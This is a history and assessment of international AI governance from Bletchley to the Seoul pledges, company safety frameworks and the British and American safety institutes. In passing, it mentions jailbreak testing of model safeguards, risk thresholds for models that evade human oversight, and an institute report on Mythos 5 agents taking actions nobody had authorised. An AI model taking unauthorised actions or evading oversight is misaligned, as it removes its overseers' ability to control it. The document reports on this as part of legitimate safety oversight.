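In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide moratorium. In May, the chief executives of three companies that worried him, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that they discussed how severe the danger to humanity's existence might be, and that the executives argued Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host one at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. He also shifted the focus of a £100 million taskforce on AI models towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking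 for a six-month pause.

Hawks in Sunak's party opposed inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Nobody knew whether China would accept, but it did and sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui. About 150 people met at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, company heads, academics and people from civil society groups.

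On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. They included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not Russia. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

### The text of the Declaration

About two weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on a draft circulating among the guests. Sunak wanted countries to agree that AI was capable of "catastrophic harm", and the draft singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Both points stayed in the final declaration. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They name misuse and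 "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as causes. They also admit that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

The American and Chinese governments both signed a statement that AI could cause an unintended catastrophe. This counts against the most pessimistic of the four claims in the previous section, that governments would ignore the risk.

The signatories asked much less of developers, going no further than encouragement. They affirmed that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing and other measures. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities.

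Governments resolved to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI "and as appropriate act". The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the declaration. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, while each country would write risk-based policies in its own way. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

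The Declaration does not mention extinction, AGI or superintelligence, although Sunak had said the risks could extend to human extinction, as Bloomberg noted in *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). It sets no threshold for capability or computing power, imposes no penalties and creates no body to monitor anyone. On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, it scores close to zero for obligation, precision and delegation. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the Declaration was the sense of the countries, "not a treaty", and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. His testimony appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

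### What was on the table

In September, Britain had announced five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working together, a view of what companies should do, joint research on safety, and a demonstration of AI's benefits. None involved limiting how capable a model anyone could build.

The companies mainly contributed written safety policies. Britain asked the leading developers to publish them, and seven did so on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The summit's roundtable on these policies, chaired by the British technology secretary, concluded that they had to develop further "in months, not years" and could not replace government standards.

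The two institutes were the most tangible result. Sunak turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the American government announced its own institute around the same time. Bloomberg read the American announcements as a sign that Washington was reluctant to cede leadership to its close ally. If so, rivalry led the two countries to set up separate testing bodies when they might have cooperated on one.

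On the second day, ten countries and the European Union agreed with nine developers, counting Google and its DeepMind laboratory as one, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Under the agreement, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure that outsiders examined models before and after release.

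Clifford told the MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, which it could do because it was the only significant company with a chat product of that kind. He expected very large commercial pressure to release the next version early, since every month of testing delays sales. An outside test that every rival must also undergo removes some of that pressure, as agreements do in the prisoner's dilemma. But the agreement was not law, and Clifford said of the companies that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

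China was not part of the plan. Clifford denied that there had been any disagreement. He said the organisers had always meant that session for "like-minded" countries, because Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out that this could change. It has, and people worldwide now download and run models published by Chinese developers.

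Participants also raised stronger ideas, and Britain listed eight to take up at later summits. Several thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested presuming models dangerous until proven safe, which would create gates that a model had to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. The gates would have come close to a binding limit, as this reference defines it, if governments had adopted them.

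### Could the summit have discussed a moratorium?

Some campaigners complained afterwards that a moratorium had not been up for discussion. In The Times, the columnist Matthew Syed found the summit encouraging but called the talk there of regulators and off switches delusional, and proposed a moratorium as the missing idea.

The official record supports them only in part. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains notes from the first day's roundtables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. It suggested that governments might in the near term impose "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some parts of frontier development, while people enjoyed the AI they already had and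 researchers worked on safety. The group added that this would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round the measures. That concern is close to Yudkowsky's 2021 objection that somebody else would build AGI anyway.

Participants discussed a pause, and the host reported this the same day, but nobody negotiated one. The next day, 2 November, Britain listed eight proposals for future summits, and a pause was not among them. The closest proposal, the gates, would have governed the release of models but left companies free to train them.

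A formal proposal probably could not have succeeded. Sunak had said on 26 October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Clifford told the MPs that the organisers had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level" while bringing China into the talks. He also said that in the summer the British side would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

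By then, however, the idea of a hard limit was respectable. Hogarth had signed the pause letter. Around the time of the summit, James W. Phillips suggested in The Spectator that the government promote a cap on the computing power used to train models. Just before the summit, a group of scientists called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability and red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China.

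An agreed moratorium was therefore out of reach in November 2023, but governments could have asked officials to work out what would justify a pause and how to verify one. They did not do this at the summit, although it would not have committed them to anything and the Teo roundtable had just raised both issues. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agreement to pause frontier development, and says it expects Britain, as the host of Bletchley, "to lead it, not duck it".

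### The scientific report

The summit's most lasting product is what was then called the "State of the Science" report. The countries present agreed to support it on 2 November, and Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without producing new research. They would identify research priorities but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the staff. Mexico is listed as a supporter of the report but not of the Declaration.

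Clifford said the idea was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, though he was wary of pushing the comparison. The organisers wanted experts without big commercial interests, mostly academics nominated by governments, so that every country could take part on equal terms. China also agreed to this and was a full participant, which it was not in the testing plan.

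An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 AI experts produced it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and other bodies. A second full edition appeared in February 2026, before the summit in New Delhi.

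The ban on recommendations probably made the report possible. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree to have somebody summarise the research, and no minister has to defend the conclusions. But the ban also makes the report's influence almost impossible to trace, because the report gives no advice for governments to follow or ignore.

No clear case has come to light of a government delaying, restricting or banning an AI system because of the report. Governments did cite the interim edition in the texts they agreed at Seoul, according to Brookings's 2024 assessment, *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. Britain commissioned and staffed the report, so its record is the obvious place to look for a stronger effect. But in February 2024, three months before the interim edition, the British government had already accepted that all countries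 would eventually want mandatory rules for the design and development of the most capable systems. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but the party's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had demanded them right after Bletchley. The Labour government had yet to legislate when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

The report may still have been useful, since an official who reads it and asks a laboratory a better question leaves no public trace. Its slow pace is a more serious weakness. Bell asked Clifford whether a document that so many countries had to agree on would be out of date immediately, and Clifford answered that the next summit was only six months away. The full editions have since come out about a year apart. Brookings points out that AI models change faster than the climate does, and suggests that a quicker,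 less formal way of assessing the risks may be needed.

### Common ground, or warm words

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said at the time that getting China and the United States to share a stage and co-sign a statement was "a major achievement in itself". Bradley quotes him in *When Rishi met Elon*. Sheehan said the politics were fraught in both countries and that it had taken creativity and legwork. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* says the summit was easy to criticise but "moved the world forward on AI safety". In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed beforehand, and that Sunak got some to go with the Declaration's "warm words".

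These writers value the process more than the text. Brookings, for example, wrote a year later that regular meetings and a network of institutes could become a key building block for cooperation, though it called the arrangement fragile and largely voluntary. Clifford, who had helped organise the summit and was hardly neutral, counted the two further summits among its main results, because governments would have to ask every few months how well they were keeping their word.

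Sceptics doubted that the Declaration committed its signatories to much. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired a roundtable, was still pleading for an AI safety network after the Declaration was signed, and presents this as a poor sign for the strength of the agreements. Kyle mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had warned the public of dangers that could end their way of life and then declined to hurry.

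For those who doubt that the summit counted as coordination, the best evidence is the British government's own conduct. In his closing speech at the AI Safety Summit (2023), Sunak spoke of giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". Five days later, the King's Speech set out the government's plans for new laws. It did not include the narrow AI bill that a parliamentary committee had recommended. An official told the committee that no one had yet shown that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

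Sheehan is right that signing was politically difficult. Sunak had to overcome opposition from his own hawks, and Washington and Beijing each had to appear beside a rival. But a government can accept these diplomatic difficulties without giving up a single training run. Signing is evidence that rivals can talk about this danger, which a pessimist in 2021 might reasonably have doubted, but it is almost no evidence that they would accept a limit that hurt their interests.

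### The five questions

1. Did the parties that matter join? For the Declaration, yes, with the United States, China and Britain all signing. For the testing plan, only in part, because China and its companies were outside it.

2. Is there a stated limit? No. The signatories recognised a danger without saying how capable a model would have to be before anyone must stop.

3. Is there verification or a penalty? The Declaration has neither. The testing plan contains the beginnings of verification. Clifford wanted governments to test each model in whatever form the public would get it, which is the right principle. But the companies kept the decision on release, and nobody could punish one for ignoring a bad result or refusing the test.

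4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it? Seven companies published policies by a date that Britain had set, and governments paid for institutes and a scientific report. Some of this was already under way. Three leading laboratories had promised Britain access to their models that summer, and the seven companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. There is no sign that anyone held back a model because of Bletchley.

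5. Did it make a later limit easier? Probably a little. Clifford said that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the summit. Afterwards governments had a common description of it, a scientific report on the way, and hosts for two more meetings, South Korea and France. They also had a written list of stronger measures, which they had put off until those meetings.

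## The Seoul pledges, 2024, and whether companies kept them

Seven companies published safety policies just before the Bletchley summit at Britain's request, and each decided for itself what to include. The next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more definite promises. On the first day, the hosts announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the following summit, in France. The framework had to set out when the organisation would stop developing or deploying a model.

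Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, from China. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

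China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. China also did not join the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the next day, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The reverse had happened at Bletchley, where the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration but Chinese companies stayed outside the testing plan.

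The ministers in Seoul hoped to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. Their examples of such risks included a model that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. The companies promised to set their own thresholds.

### How the pledge works

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI policy texts, reproduces the commitments in full. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds and give specific examples. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

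Next, the company describes the safeguards that will keep risk below its thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Finally, it states what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

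OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes them in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while building it.

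People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Holden Karnofsky, who called promises based on it "if-then commitments" in work for the Carnegie Endowment. He also thought companies adopting them voluntarily could produce a prototype for later regulation. Nobody at Bletchley had accepted any condition for stopping, so Seoul was a clear advance on paper.

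But the company itself sets the threshold, decides how to test, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders can argue that the pledge doesn't apply to its models. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them.

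*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that this might be the best possible commitment short of every company adopting the same specific policy. But it expressed regret that the pledges included nothing on alignment or the risks of using models inside the company, and concern that people might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless framework.

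### The earlier pledges to the White House

The companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from the seven companies that later published policies for Bletchley. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They agreed to study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They accepted a general duty to make products safe before release, but did not specify when they would hold a model back.

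Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the words of the original text, and scored all sixteen companies on them. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The two researchers' disagreements show how vague the promises were, since nobody had specified, for instance, what it takes to "empower" a trust and safety team.

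The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 items), followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 76.7. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92.2 percent. Eight of the sixteen make no images or sound, so they met most of those items without doing anything, but the other eight still averaged 83.9 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The company scores it lists are consistent with the lower figure.

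A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to keep quiet, especially about security. High scores don't necessarily mean that the pledges changed anything, either. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them, while only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The study measures disclosure fairly well, but it could not measure what the pledges changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within six months of any such pledge, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it.

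### Who published a framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because the companies promised to publish a document by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories that month. According to its press release, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the pledge.

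By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and eight had not, according to Zhang and colleagues, who drew on METR's count. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names only six companies without one. It puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category because IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. Neither is a framework for severe risks from frontier models, so eight is the better figure for the pledge as written.

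Some of the missing companies may have had little to write about. Inflection AI lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. This explanation is less plausible for Mistral AI, Europe's leading developer, or for Zhipu. Neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to evidence gathered for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The pledge contained no penalty for missing the deadline.

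None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by the end of 2025 either. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul, promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess models before release and test them throughout their life. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. In October 2025 a broad coalition called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Despite its record on the Seoul pledges, Zhipu was the only one of the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute whose chief executive had signed.

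### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could publish a framework that left out the promise to stop. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for conditions under which the company would halt a model's development or deployment. The table sorts all twenty signatories accordingly.

| Conditions for halting | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
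| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The signatories' central promise was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. By the end of 2025, only six of the twenty had put both halves of this promise into their own policies, and four of those six have since weakened that commitment.

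In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8.

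Those scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and point out that AI companies have had a few years to develop what aviation built up over decades. They scored whether a commitment existed, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to be useful. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Comparing the companies with what they have already shown to be feasible avoids relying on that standard. A framework combining the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

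They found the frameworks weakest where the Seoul pledge most depended on precision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used discretionary language even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The Future of Life Institute raised the same problem in 2026, reporting that OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisory group and that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.

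Companies have nonetheless acted on these documents. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required this, though few outsiders could have forced the company to comply. But the same year xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

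### Moving the thresholds

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them, and xAI is the clearest example. Its draft framework for the Paris deadline contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August xAI published its final framework without them.

Other companies tie their limits to what their competitors do. This seems sensible, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but such limits can rise over time. Suppose two companies each promise never to release a model more than 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and then take turns releasing models right at that limit. After ten releases, the risk is about 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though both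 companies have kept their promises.

The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes publicly as a safeguard against such drift. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without any clear justification. A company that changes a commitment without clearly justifying it breaks the Seoul pledge even if the change is harmless, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is an improvement or a retreat.

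Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. The company had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, after developing it with METR. It had committed to pausing development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, but version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept its policy of publishing its plans and assessments, now as safety roadmaps and risk reports.

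Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. As in the racing game in the first section, a company that holds back alone does worst, and another developer, possibly a less careful one, may build the dangerous technology anyway. Yudkowsky had made the same point about laboratories that back off, but he concluded that everybody must stop, while Anthropic concluded that it need not stop alone.

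METR's policy director, in remarks that Zhang and colleagues quote from TIME, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic risks. He feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step sets off an alarm because there is no clear yes-or-no threshold. His criticism carries weight because METR had helped design the original policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of moving the goalposts, since all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on competitors. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change but still ranked the company first of nine for safety overall.

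Anthropic has the stronger argument on one point. If it was not going to pause while its rivals raced ahead, it is more useful for everyone to know that than to rely on a promise that would fail when needed. But its rivals were already racing when it made the promise in 2023 and repeated it in Seoul in 2024, so the collective action problem was already apparent. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic has now made an exception for that situation.

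Conditional promises can work if every competitor makes a matching one and each can check on the others. In June 2026 the four companies had no such arrangement.

It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. The text contains no exception for companies whose competitors are doing worse. But it allows signatories' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to "evolve", and the promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV. Read literally, the text lets a signatory drop even that promise if it says so publicly and gives reasons, and Anthropic did both. A stricter reader could answer that only the methods may change, and that signatories must still stop at some point because the first outcome they agreed to was managing the risks of their models effectively. The pledge created no body to interpret it, so nobody has the authority to settle this.

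Anthropic has kept revising its policy. In November 2026, METR's index *Published company policies* listed nine versions, five of them from February 2026 or later.

### Which companies wrote one because of Seoul

By the test of depth, a kept promise counts only to the extent that it changed what the company did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs by the end of 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit, which may have hurried it. The promise to publish a framework therefore required almost nothing new of these three companies, which led the field.

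Another seven of the sixteen companies wrote a framework afterwards: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Several of these frameworks came out within days of the Paris summit. This is good evidence that the Seoul pledges made a difference, since companies acting for their own reasons would be unlikely to all finish in the same week. Laws are a less likely cause, because the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI both came later in 2025, although companies could already see the European rules coming. METR (2025) also credits the commitments for the documents from IBM and Samsung. It is harder to tell whether the pledges influenced Magic and NVIDIA, since a company can wait to join a pledge until it is ready to meet it.

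The scores from Stelling and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the newcomers promised. The three companies that already had policies averaged 29 percent, and the seven that wrote theirs after Seoul averaged about 16 percent. Among the newcomers, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published shorter policies for Bletchley. Seoul therefore led to new written promises, mostly from companies that were not leading the field, and these were less substantial than the promises the leaders had already made.

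The promise to stop is deeper, at least as written, because companies that plan to build ever more capable models would have to change those plans a great deal to keep it. The evidence on whether they would keep it is poor, because few outsiders can see when a company reaches the point where the promise applies. The best evidence so far is that four of the six companies with the fullest version of the promise had weakened it within about two years of the summit.

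### The five questions

1. Did the parties that matter join? Most of them did. The signatories included every leading American developer, but DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed out, and so did the Chinese government. The three Chinese companies that signed have mostly ignored the central requirement.

2. Is there a stated limit? Yes, in form, which is more than Bletchley produced. But each company draws its own line, often in words that nobody can measure, and can redraw it.

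3. Is there verification or a penalty? The pledge has neither. Journalists and nonprofits can count published frameworks, but cannot see whether companies follow them. California has since added a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework for such laws, so the pause commitment it dropped may never have been something California could enforce.

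4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it? At least seven companies wrote a framework that they probably would not have written so soon, if at all. Nobody has shown that a company held back a model because of what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic's extra safeguards in 2025 came from a policy that was older than the summit.

5. Did it make a later limit easier? This is where Seoul did best. The EU's code of practice, California's law of September 2025 and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, all require developers of the most capable models to have a framework with thresholds and safeguards, much as the companies had promised to do. Karnofsky's hope that voluntary promises would become a prototype for law has come true to that extent. California's legislators, however, also copied the weakest feature of the prototype, since the developer still decides where the line goes.

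## The safety institutes and their network

The Seoul pledges left each company to test its own models and judge the results, whereas a safety institute lets a government test them itself. Other governments followed Britain and the United States in founding institutes, and in November 2024 ten members formed a network. The institutes have staff, money and early access to models. If the soft cooperation since 2023 has held back any dangerous system, they are the most likely place to find the evidence.

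### What the British institute does

Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research organisation in the government's technology department and does not license models. *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them.

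The institute sees unreleased models because companies choose to show them. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and usually gets a new model before the public does. Its staff measure what skilled people can get the model to do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They also test its safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its developer has tried to block.

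Both kinds of test are necessary because a developer can release one model to the public in a safer form and to a few partners in a more dangerous one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. A tester who measured only the model's abilities would learn almost nothing about whether Fable 5 was safe to sell.

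The testers' findings go to the developer, which can fix the flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Findings also go to ministers. In April 2026 the institute tested an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users, and judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model before it. According to the law firm Wiggin, two ministers repeated this in an open letter warning business leaders about the speed of progress. The institute also publishes some results, including a later report on Mythos 5 agents taking actions nobody had authorised.

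The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute, and complained in September that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. It also cannot stop a release. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That may be sensible for an AI tool that screens job applicants, but a model that can break into computer systems has no single point of use and no obvious existing regulator.

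### The American body and the changes of name

The American institute does similar work with far less money. Mint puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, after a £240 million government grant in 2025, and the American institute's at $10 million. This comparison overstates the difference in what the two governments can do, because American security agencies also test models.

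| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name at founding | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| Parent body | Technology department | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
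| Yearly budget | About £66 million | About $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Own power to block a release | None | None |

Britain was the first country to drop "safety" from its institute's name, replacing it with "security". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All these examples involve people misusing AI, whereas alignment researchers worry most about AI that nobody controls. The institute has kept studying that danger, as in its report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, so the new name seems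 to have changed how ministers present the work more than what the staff do.

The American change went further. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Department gave the renamed centre some tasks similar to the old institute's, such as voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluations of risks to national security. It also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre can therefore help other countries measure AI, but is supposed to resist if they use the measurements to restrict American companies.

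The American centre's second renaming was mostly a change of wording. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. The centre's new title therefore does not refer to AI that far exceeds people. The centre's tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page singles out the risks of cyber-attacks and of biological and chemical weapons, which NIST calls "demonstrable".

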